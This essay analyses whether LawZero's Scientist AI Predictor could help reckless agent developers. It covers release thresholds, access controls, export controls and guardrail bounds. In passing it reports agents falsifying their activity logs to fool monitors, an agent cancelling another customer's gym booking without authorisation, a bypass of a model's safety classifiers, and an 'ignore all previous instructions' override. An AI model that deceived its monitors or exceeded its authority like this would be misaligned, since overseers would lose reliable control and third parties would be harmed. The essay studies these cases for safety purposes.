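A Predictor well behind the leading agents would offer their developers little, but it would also be a poor guardrail for those agents. Bengio said at the launch that it was "really important that the guardrail AI be at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World. So if LawZero wants to guard the most capable agents, it can't answer the objection by promising to keep its Predictor behind them.

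A guardrail for weaker agents would help other developers less. A Predictor that only matched the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, could guard agents built on those models while giving their developers very little they didn't already have. Many companies use such agents, so the guardrail would still be useful. A guardrail also has to match an agent mainly at forecasting harm, which in principle it could do without special expertise in training neural networks. But a very general agent could cause harm in so many ways that its guardrail would need to cover most subjects.

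One critic of the 2025 proposal expects LawZero to always lag behind labs that let their AI explore. If that is right, premise 1 of the objection fails, and rivals would gain little general intelligence from the Predictor. The Predictor would also be less useful as a guardrail for leading agents, for the same reason.

However, a Predictor could help rivals even if it were worse than the leading agents at most things. In the test by Wen and colleagues, training on past results mattered more than general ability, so a Predictor could still be the best available tool for deciding which experiment to run.

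### What rivals already have

The gain also depends on what developers can do without LawZero, which by late 2026 is a great deal. Bengio's September account of why agents misbehave describes "agentic training", in which models learn by trial and error to use software and deal with people, as an ordinary part of how companies make their most advanced models. Those companies therefore don't need to convert a predictor into an agent.

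Other developers can start from open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap in ability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measures give a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that the open model DeepSeek R1 reached in January 2025, 4.3 months later. More recently the gap has been larger on tests whose questions are not public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also gives longer lags for particular skills.

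| What the test measured | Date of result | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4–6 months |
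| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8–10 months |

The difference between scores on public and private tests suggests that developers of open models train them partly to do well on the public ones, so the lag in everyday work may be longer still. But private tests may also overstate the lag, because researchers who want to keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose mistakes can lower the scores.

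These models are useful agents, whatever the exact lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. They can also do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

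This puts a rough limit on what a rival would gain from conversion. If the Predictor were about as intelligent as the best closed models, and the rival's alternative were to wait for an equally intelligent open model, stealing the weights would save it perhaps four to ten months. The true figure could be outside this range, because the benchmark analysis measures how long ago closed models reached the abilities of today's open models, not how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. A converted Predictor might also be a worse agent than an equally intelligent open model that has practised acting as one.

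No such limit applies to research acceleration. If a leading company used the Predictor to improve its own agents faster, everybody would get more capable agents sooner, since open-weight models would presumably continue to follow some way behind. So a well-known company with contracted access to the Predictor might gain far more than someone who stole it. Whether this counts as a gain for unrestricted agents depends on how careful that company is, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that competition lets companies be careful enough.

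### A different kind of ability

The Predictor might give developers a new capability rather than more of what they already have. That capability would most likely be calibrated prediction over long periods.

Agents learn best from practice when they can make thousands of attempts and quickly see the results. Nobody can do this with a plan that takes five years. A system that gave reliable probabilities for such plans would have an ability that is hard to get from more practice, and a developer could combine the system with an existing agent that was better at everything else. The length of the open-weight lag would then be a poor measure of the gain, because no model that a rival could wait for would have the same ability.

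Calibration alone is not enough to help a developer choose between projects. If 30% of large projects succeed, a system that gives every project a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which projects are more likely to succeed. A more informative system might correctly give half the projects a 50% chance and the other half a 10% chance. Its average squared error would be 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the first system. A developer who chose only from the better half would succeed 50% of the time instead of 30%.

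LawZero's theory supports stronger claims about the Predictor's honesty than about how informative its answers will be. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, the Predictor will almost never be highly confident when the evidence doesn't justify it. On questions about the distant future, it may therefore often give answers close to the base rate. An agent would still benefit from knowing when not to trust a plan, but less than it would from being able to predict events five years ahead.

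Finding out would also take years, because a five-year forecast can't be fully checked any sooner. A developer can check a forecast about a training run within days, so a rival would have to judge the Predictor's long-range answers largely by how accurate its shorter ones had been. For now, the accuracy of those long-range answers is the most important unknown in estimating the gain. Converting a Predictor that merely kept pace with the leading models into an agent would save rivals months at most, while converting one with a new and valuable ability might save them much more.

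### The precedent of human feedback

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict these judgments, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, thought the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI would involve people judging its actions. He wanted a basic version in place so that researchers could work on its flaws.

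OpenAI later used RLHF, a method developed partly for safety, to help build ChatGPT, a very successful commercial product. Bengio and colleagues now name RLHF among the causes of the unintended goals that they designed Scientist AI to avoid.

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends RLHF research. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He also doubted that holding back useful methods is a good way to slow AI down, because people would underestimate what AI could do for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they found out. In a footnote added later, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

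Oliver Habryka replied in the comments that he thought the effect was much larger. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. He also rejected the claim that others would have done the same work. Apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system by then.

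Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't realized how good language models had become. He thought people would soon have found this out some other way. He also thought an estimate of $10 billion in extra investment was far too high, until he learned that Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, an increase of only 2–5%. He then estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought much of the extra money would go directly into building general AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks.

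Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon provided something closer to a test of how much RLHF mattered commercially. It behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable, and Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product companies could sell and one they couldn't. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not.

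These estimates are all guesses, and even the largest is only about four months. But Christiano and Habryka knew the field well and were discussing an existing product, and their estimates still differed by a factor of about four to eight. Forecasts of the gain from an unbuilt Predictor should be at least as uncertain. Habryka was also more worried about the number of companies that ChatGPT had drawn into the race than about the lost weeks, and an estimate in months can leave out that effect entirely.

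If LawZero argues that rivals would soon build an equally good predictor without its help, it has to lower its estimate of the benefits of its work as well as the harms. Christiano conceded that the most compelling argument against the value of his work on RLHF was that safety researchers could have waited. He had hoped to build more advanced methods on top of RLHF, but those methods only started to work on much larger models than he had expected, and by then other people would have developed RLHF.

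RLHF is an imperfect guide to Scientist AI. Christiano argued that RLHF made models more useful without directly adding the abilities that make AI dangerous, whereas LawZero intends to build a highly intelligent system, which makes the Predictor more worrying. But other labs could copy RLHF from a published description, while most of the Predictor's value would be in an expensive set of weights.

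### Whether the objection proves too much

Faster chips, better training data and clearer explanations of how neural networks work can all help someone build an unrestricted agent. If that were enough reason to reject a project, it would also be enough to reject most useful AI research, including much of the research on safety. It would certainly be enough to reject the agents that companies already sell, which need no conversion and give rivals revenue, ideas and answers to train on. A critic can consistently oppose all of this along with Scientist AI, but one who opposes only Scientist AI has to explain what makes it different.

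*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* proposes judging a project by how much it helps safety relative to how much it helps capabilities. By this standard, the dual-use objection no longer threatens most research, because a small gain for rivals doesn't rule out a project with a large benefit. The ratio can mislead when projects differ in size, though. A project that brings safe agents forward by 12 months and dangerous ones by 3 months has a ratio of 4, while one that brings them forward by 1 month and 0.05 months has a ratio of 20. The larger project may well do more good despite its lower ratio. The post also suggests that people who have many ideas and drop them readily will get better ratios than people committed to one big idea. That is slightly awkward for LawZero, which was set up to pursue one big idea, though it can still choose which uses of that idea to develop.

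Whether a discovery does more good than harm also depends on what other researchers are about to find. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) compares research to a technology tree in a game, where each discovery makes others easier to reach. The same Predictor might therefore be harmless in one year and dangerous in another. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* adds that the effect of any idea, even an advance in safety, depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

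By this standard, Scientist AI could still be a special case. Few safety projects aim to build a system as generally intelligent as the leading agents, and even fewer plan to keep all the safeguards against misuse outside the model's weights. LawZero also wants people to use the system for AI research, where its honesty would make companies more willing to rely on it.

Most of these features are design or policy choices that LawZero could change, and none of them sets Scientist AI apart while it remains a plan or a modest fine-tuned model. They would set it apart if LawZero trained a Predictor that could judge how to build agents better than anything rivals could get elsewhere. The objection would then apply more strongly to Scientist AI than to a faster chip or another chatbot. Until then, someone who wants to build an unrestricted agent would gain more from downloading an existing model.

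## Can access to the predictor be controlled?

A finished Predictor could be much more useful to a reckless developer than any model now available for download. According to premise 4 of the dual-use objection, nobody could keep it from such developers without giving up most of its benefit. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed dealing with misuse through a combination of technical guardrails built from Scientist AI itself, security around its use, and law. They said much more about the guardrails than about the other two.

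### How the Scaffold decides what to release

Before the Scaffold passes on an answer, it has the Predictor estimate the chance of a harmful event if the user gets the answer and if the user gets nothing. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the Scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

The guardrail in the 2025 paper rejected an output if its estimated risk was above a threshold. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues count only the risk that the answer adds:

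added risk = log [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the chance of harm if the Scaffold releases the answer and p₀ is the chance if it withholds it. Each term is a log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

In LawZero's toxin example, the recipe has a 55% chance of working, but the Scaffold withholds this answer because releasing it has a 30% chance of leading to harm.

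The rule needs the probability of harm if the Scaffold withheld the answer, which LawZero doesn't give. If it were 2%, the added risk would be about 3.0. If it were 28%, perhaps because the user was going to try the recipe anyway, the added risk would be only 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, which allows an answer to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 1.65, the Scaffold would block the answer in the first case and release it in the second. The rule therefore measures a kind of counterfactual gain for each answer, in harm rather than months.

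The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. For example, a doctor may need to know whether two drugs are dangerous together.

A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose the Scaffold tells users that a useless toxin recipe has a 1% chance of working, since the recipe can do little harm, but answers "noprediction" for a recipe with a 55% chance. Anyone who has seen both responses can guess that "noprediction" means the recipe may well work. To avoid this, the Scaffold would have to refuse questions about toxin recipes whether or not the recipes work, including questions from people who treat poisoning.

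The usual tricks for getting round a chatbot's safeguards should be less effective against the Predictor. If a user writes "ignore all previous instructions", LawZero expects the system to treat this only as evidence that somebody wrote those words. The Predictor could also assign a low probability to a user's claim to work at a hospital. But the 2026 paper predicts only partial resistance to hostile queries, and it doesn't rule out attacks on the training data or on the software that contextualizes it.

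### A question about training agents

Suppose a user asks whether method A will raise a coding agent's success rate by more than method B. If the answer leads to harm, the harm may come years later, when somebody runs a better agent without safeguards, and it may be spread over thousands of people. The same answer could also help a company fix the software that hospitals use.

The designers have to decide what counts as harm. If they choose "somebody dies within a month because of this answer", nearly every question about training agents will pass. The 2026 paper discusses harmful events such as the system escaping human oversight and one actor gaining too many resources, but not somebody else building an unrestricted agent. The designers could add this, because they can describe harm in ordinary language.

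Suppose they choose "an unrestricted agent causes a disaster within ten years". The Predictor puts the chance at 20% if the Scaffold withholds the answer and 20.1% if it releases it. The added risk is 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.5, so the Scaffold releases the answer. But an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is a large risk to take for one answer about coding agents.

The answer passes so easily partly because log-odds reflect proportional changes when a harm is rare. The same rise of 0.1 percentage points would count about 110 times as much if it took the chance from 0.1% to 0.2%. That weighting makes sense for poisonings, which are rare unless somebody helps. But several companies are already racing to build agents, so the chance of a disaster may be fairly high whatever Scientist AI does. The rule gives the same rise less weight as that chance gets closer to 50%.

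LawZero could set a separate threshold for this kind of harm, and a threshold of 0.005 would block the answer. The Predictor would then have to distinguish 20% from 20.1% in a ten-year forecast. This is less difficult than it sounds, because many of the Predictor's errors would affect both numbers equally and cancel out. Still, a threshold that low would also block many harmless answers, since almost any advance in computing makes agents slightly easier to build.

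The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. In it, users ask 10,000 questions about training neural networks, and 100 of these come from people developing unrestricted agents.

| Threshold | Withheld from those developers (of 100) | Withheld from everyone else (of 9,900) | Others refused per developer's question refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 60 | 800 | 13 |
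| Low | 90 | 3,000 | 33 |

The formula has no term for benefit, so a cure for a disease counts no more than the answer to an idle question. Designers can account for lost scientific benefits only through the threshold, which they have to choose before they know what the questions will be.

Anthropic has already had to make this trade-off in trying to prevent cyberattacks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes small AI systems, called classifiers, that monitor its Claude Fable 5 model for dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

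Anthropic reduces the disruption to users by sending blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. LawZero could do something similar with a less capable Predictor. But Anthropic's classifiers look for a recognizable subject, software flaws and how to exploit them. Work on unrestricted agents is harder to recognize because it looks like any other AI research. Even a very good check on single answers may also miss dangerous help that is spread across many of them.

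### Refusing whole subjects

LawZero could refuse nearly all questions about AI instead of judging each answer. The service would still answer questions about proteins, batteries and the climate, but only approved users would get answers about how to train AI systems. This would have little effect on most hospitals. It is probably the best counterexample to premise 4, since it would keep much of the scientific benefit and still deny most developers the help they want.

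It would work less well for research that relies on AI. Biologists train neural networks to predict protein shapes, and some of their questions about training would be the same as an agent developer's. Safety researchers would need approval too. LawZero would have to make an exception for itself, because it wants to use Scientist AI to study how to build safe agents.

Developers could also disguise a question about training agents as one about minimizing a mathematical function, because training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a measure of error. A capable Predictor might detect the disguise, but the Scaffold would then also have to refuse similar questions from some mathematicians.

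Refusing to answer questions on whole subjects would mainly limit research acceleration. It would do little to prevent conversion, because a converted agent asks the Predictor about its task, such as whether a restaurant will have a table, and needn't mention AI.

### Keeping the weights on a server

The Scaffold's checks are separate from the Predictor's weights, so they protect the system only if LawZero keeps the weights. Developers usually keep a model's weights by offering the model as a service. Users send questions to the developer's computers and get back answers without having a copy of the model.

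Leading American companies already control access to their models. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models stay in the United States while people around the world use them through the cloud. A company can also offer different versions to different users. For example, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

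LawZero could copy this arrangement by letting anyone use the predictor for medicine but only a few people use it for AI research. The Scaffold's estimate of harm can also depend on the context of a question, which might include who is asking. A university that LawZero had vetted could then get an answer that an anonymous user could not.

A service can also watch for suspicious patterns, but it would have to keep the records itself because the Predictor doesn't remember earlier questions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to help it find and stop attacks on the safeguards, and that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. The drawbacks might be greater for LawZero, because some hospitals couldn't send patients' details to a service that stored them.

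A user without the weights could still turn the Predictor into an agent by running a simple loop through the service. A very large number of questions could be a sign of this, because an agent that compared hundreds of plans before each action would ask far more questions than a doctor would. LawZero could therefore limit how many questions each user may ask. But the experiment generator that Bengio and colleagues propose for scientists would also need many answers, so LawZero would have to raise the limit for some users and again decide whom to trust.

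The weights themselves would need protection from hackers and dishonest staff. A developer can encrypt them, limit who may use the computers that hold them, and require two people to approve any copy. It can also limit how fast data leaves the building, which works because the weights are so large. A Predictor with a trillion one-byte parameters would take up a terabyte. A million answers a day, each with a two-kilobyte explanation, would total only two gigabytes. At two gigabytes a day, a thief would need 500 days to copy the weights.

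Such a limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a determined intelligence service might find another way in. LawZero is also small compared with the companies that own today's leading models. The planned computing infrastructure in Canada would let LawZero keep the weights on machines it controls, but securing them well would take experienced staff as well as money.

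Pressure to make more copies could be harder to resist. A company that checked every action of its agents with Scientist AI might want the Predictor on its own computers, to save time and keep its business private. A government that helped pay for the project might also want a copy. If each site had a 2% chance each year of having the weights stolen, independently of the others, ten sites would have about an 18% chance of at least one theft per year.

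Security protects only the copies of the Predictor that LawZero has made. A rival could still use the published method to train its own, with whatever safeguards it wanted, although LawZero could keep the engineering details secret.

### What the United States restricted in June 2026

Governments can sometimes prevent what a developer can't. In June 2026 the United States tried a voluntary measure and, ten days later, a compulsory one.

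The voluntary measure was President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which AI developers could let the government access a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The order explicitly did not authorize compulsory licences for new models.

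The framework applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. Even if a Predictor were the best tool for deciding how to train an agent, it might not qualify if it were only moderately good at finding software flaws. A government that wanted to limit help with building agents would need a different test, and there is no agreed one.

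The compulsory measure came after Amazon found it could get round Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government applied export controls to both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

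Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its own tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. In the terms of LawZero's release rule, Anthropic was arguing that the added risk was close to zero. On 26 June the government allowed a list of organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

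The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a model within hours if a company in its territory runs the model as a service. Canada could presumably do the same to LawZero with a suitable law. This is an advantage over releasing the weights, because nobody can take them back once they are released. But the government acted only after Fable 5 had been public for three days, and in that time a developer could have asked it a lot of questions.

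The controls also sorted people by nationality, which is a poor measure of how careful they are. The order cut off a German hospital. An American company with reckless plans also lost access, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. The government used export law because it was the power available, though its authority to do so was doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of technology-transfer laws to control the mere use of a model. Just Security also called its breadth unprecedented. An earlier rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration had withdrawn it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review noted.

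Export controls are least effective against models whose weights are already public. Reddie writes that governments can't practically contain these models after publication. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, found the same flaws as Fable 5, so turning off Fable 5 did not eliminate the ability to find them.

A government could try to restrict ideas as well as models. The US Atomic Energy Act makes some nuclear research secret, and policymakers have suggested classifying some AI research similarly. Such a law would conflict with the First Amendment, which protects research papers as speech. It would also come late for Scientist AI, since the proposal has already been published.

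### Who would decide

Restricting access also conflicts with LawZero's wish to make AI a "global public good". Economists define a public good as something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as the light from a lighthouse. A restricted service has neither property, because LawZero can refuse people and its computers can answer only a limited number of questions a day.

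The phrase makes more sense if the public good is what people learn from Scientist AI. LawZero could keep the Predictor on its own servers and publish the cures and materials it helps scientists discover. Somebody would still have to decide which scientists may use it, and which discoveries about AI should stay unpublished because they would be too useful to agent developers.

Setting the threshold and defining harm are also decisions about access. Bengio and colleagues say that people should choose what counts as harm, and they require the Scaffold to follow explicit, auditable criteria. One advantage of keeping the restraint in ordinary code is that an outside inspector could read the threshold and ask why it was 0.5, which is harder to do with refusals that a company has trained into a model's weights.

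LawZero's staff could make these decisions, as AI companies mostly do now. Reddie warns that governing how people use AI turns private firms into gatekeepers whose commercial interests may differ from the public's. LawZero has less reason than a company to sell access to a customer it doesn't fully trust. But it will depend on the Canadian and German governments for much of its money, and either might want its own companies to get access first.

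The American example is not very encouraging about leaving the decision to governments. US officials help choose trusted partners under a framework they reportedly completed in early August but did not publish, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. On the day it received the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts.

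Another model is the way observatories allocate time on large telescopes. Astronomers submit proposals, and a panel of other scientists chooses the best ones. A similar panel could approve whole projects for Scientist AI, so that nobody would have to judge each question. Its members would need to understand how research on agents can go wrong. The process would also be slow, and a hospital studying a new infection might not be able to wait.

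Too strict an access policy could increase the number of Predictors that LawZero doesn't control. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the June order gave foreign customers a reason not to depend on American AI. Similarly, if scientists in India or Brazil could lose Scientist AI because of a decision in Ottawa or Berlin, their governments would have a good reason to pay for their own Predictor.

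One critic of Bengio's 2023 post objected to leaving the ethics to people, because some scientists have bad ethics and an AI that only informs scientists will inform them too. The critic suspected that an agent with good ethics would be safer than a tool with none. LawZero would reply that nobody knows how to build such an agent reliably, and the recent record of AI agents supports this. But the critic is right that a Predictor with no values of its own depends entirely on the ethics of the people who control it.

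### Human cloning and nuclear power

In his 2023 post, Bengio cited agreements on nuclear power and human cloning as examples for AI, though he acknowledged that digital technology might bring new difficulties. A reader had pointed out that cloning and AI differ in the disgust they provoke and the profit they offer.

The Predictor would also be easier to copy than a person. Cloning a person would take a laboratory, human eggs and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy, all to produce one baby. Somebody with the Predictor's weights and enough storage could make a thousand copies in an afternoon, and no inspector would notice.

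Nuclear power is a closer comparison for training a Predictor, though not for copying one. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants because these are large and need unusual equipment. Training a leading AI model also takes a large building full of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Countries could agree to report such buildings and let inspectors see what runs in them, but inspectors would have trouble telling whether a Predictor or an agent was being trained. Finding a stolen Predictor would be even harder, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

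Another reader replied to Bengio that bad actors, especially states, could use an open-source version or develop their own. The reader thought the best protection against a country like North Korea was for the United States to have better AI. That advice would encourage the race Bengio wants to slow down, but the point about states is hard to dismiss. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2025 paper that regulations and treaties can reduce the danger from hostile actors but can't remove it.

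The reply is less convincing about everyone else. A rich government could afford to train a Predictor from the published method, and could perhaps steal one. Most companies could do neither, and a start-up that had to apply to LawZero for access might well give up and use an ordinary open-weight model.

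## Does its use as a guardrail offset the risk?

Access controls will probably not keep Scientist AI away from every reckless developer, but building it could still make the world safer on balance. Its proponents want to attach it to agents that companies already run, to block dangerous actions. This is their second reply to the dual-use objection, and it challenges premise 5, that the added danger exceeds the danger the system removes. The reply depends on how well the guardrail works and how many dangerous agents have one.

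### Checking an agent's action

In the guardrail Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper, Scientist AI works out the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the chance that a proposed action would break the rule under at least one of them, and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an incident that such a check might have prevented. An Australian man asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not verify who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man had not asked for this and told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the reservation.

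Imagine a guardrail with the rule "don't harm other customers", which has two plausible readings (the numbers are invented):

| Reading of the rule | Chance that this is the right reading | Chance that the action breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't injure other customers or take their money | 90% | 2% |
| Don't take away anything that another customer has | 10% | 97% |

The average chance of breaking the rule is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 11.5%, so a guardrail that used the average with a 20% threshold would allow the action. But the action has at least a 97% chance of breaking at least one reading of the rule, so Scientist AI would block it.

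This caution can also block ordinary actions. If "don't leave any other customer worse off" also counted as a plausible reading, the guardrail would stop the agent from booking the last place in a class, because the next person to try would find it full. So the designers' choice of which readings count as plausible matters as much as the threshold.

In Lu and Bengio's design, blocking an action doesn't have to end the task, because the software around the agent can also ask for a new plan, add restrictions, pass the decision to a person or switch to a safer fallback. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch would fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio also suggests checking an agent's inputs, so that the monitor could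 reject a dangerous request before the agent starts work.

The guardrail also needs accurate information about what the agent is doing. During security tests at OpenAI in 2026, agents found ways to make their activity records show a different command from the one they had run. According to Lu and Bengio, about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that relied on those records would have judged the wrong action. Lu and Bengio therefore want to combine the Predictor with ordinary limits on what an agent can access, and with monitoring through a one-way channel that the agent can't alter.

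### The most cautious plausible theory

Even when a rule's meaning is clear, the guardrail's predictions of an action's effects may be uncertain. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper limit on the chance of harm that would hold despite this uncertainty.

They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories about the world, all compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Following whichever member predicts the most harm is safer, because the correct estimate can't be higher. Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the method drops the least plausible before looking for the highest estimate.

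To do this, it ranks the theories from most to least probable given the evidence. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, which is the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. In this invented example, α is 5%:

| Theory | Probability | Fraction of running total | Predicted chance of harm | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 100% | 1% | yes |
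| B | 30% | 33% | 2% | yes |
| C | 8% | 8% | 40% | yes |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% | no |

The highest prediction among the theories kept is 40%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold would block the action. The weighted average of all four predictions is 6.2%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action.

The theorem gives a condition for relying on the highest prediction. Let P(true theory) be the probability of the true theory before any evidence comes in, and let δ be the risk of failure that the designers accept. If

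α < δ × P(true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest prediction among the theories kept, however long the system runs.

The proof uses the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the theory that produced it. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, its fraction of the running total is greater than α, because the total can't exceed 1. The method then keeps the true theory, so its highest prediction is at least as high as the true one.

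A simpler version of the guardrail considers only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. It works once the system has seen enough independent examples, but the theorem doesn't specify how many. An agent's observations also aren't independent, because each action affects what the agent sees next.

The main weakness of the bound is that α has to be very small. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, α must be below one in a hundred million. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests halving a theory's starting probability for every extra bit in its description. A theory that takes 20 bits to describe would then start at about one in a million, and a theory of the whole world, which would need far more bits, would start far lower.

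With such a small α, the system would keep some very strange theories, and one of them might predict disaster from almost any action. More evidence eliminates theories that have made bad predictions, but not a theory that agrees with all the observations so far and differs from the others only about an untried action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among six open problems.

Several of the other problems arise because a neural network can only approximate the probabilities. In the same post, Bengio explains that assigning too much probability to a false theory is fairly harmless, since it only makes the guardrail more cautious. A missing theory is much more dangerous because it may be the one that predicts the harm. It is also hard to discover, since a network seldom generates theories to which it assigns a low probability. Bengio's partial remedy is to make sure the network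 evaluates every theory people have written down, so that it would miss only dangers that people had missed too.

An agent could also look for actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, or tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the evidence can't distinguish a theory about harm from a theory about *recorded* harm. The two theories would make different predictions about an action that harmed somebody and deleted the record. With a small enough α, the method would probably keep both theories, so it could block the first attempt at tampering if the designers had counted tampering as a harm.

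Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. An agent got up to 25 pulls and learned which levers paid best, but the machine exploded if a payout was too high, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Over 10,000 games, a very small α prevented most explosions by rejecting nearly every pull, so the agent earned little. An α close to 1 rejected few pulls, so explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

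Even a guardrail that knew the true risks let the agent die often when it allowed a 10% risk on each pull. At that risk every time, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%.

A company's agent might take thousands of actions a day, so its guardrail would need a much lower threshold for each action, and that would make overcaution worse.

### Tests of predictive guardrails

LawZero does not appear to have published a test of its guardrail on a working agent. The only study with measurements on LawZero's research page doesn't test a guardrail, and the July 2026 safety paper by Bengio and colleagues is theoretical.

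Other researchers have tested guardrails made from ordinary language models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had a model predict the consequences of each action that an agent proposed. If the model predicted a violation, the agent had to revise the action before carrying it out. On office-style computer tasks, the guardrail improved the safety scores of all four agents (all scores are out of 100):

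| Agent | Safety without guardrail | Safety with guardrail | Task completion without guardrail | Task completion with guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The guardrail closed between 9% and 36% of the gap to a perfect safety score, and the agents used about six times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The share of simulated household tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three.

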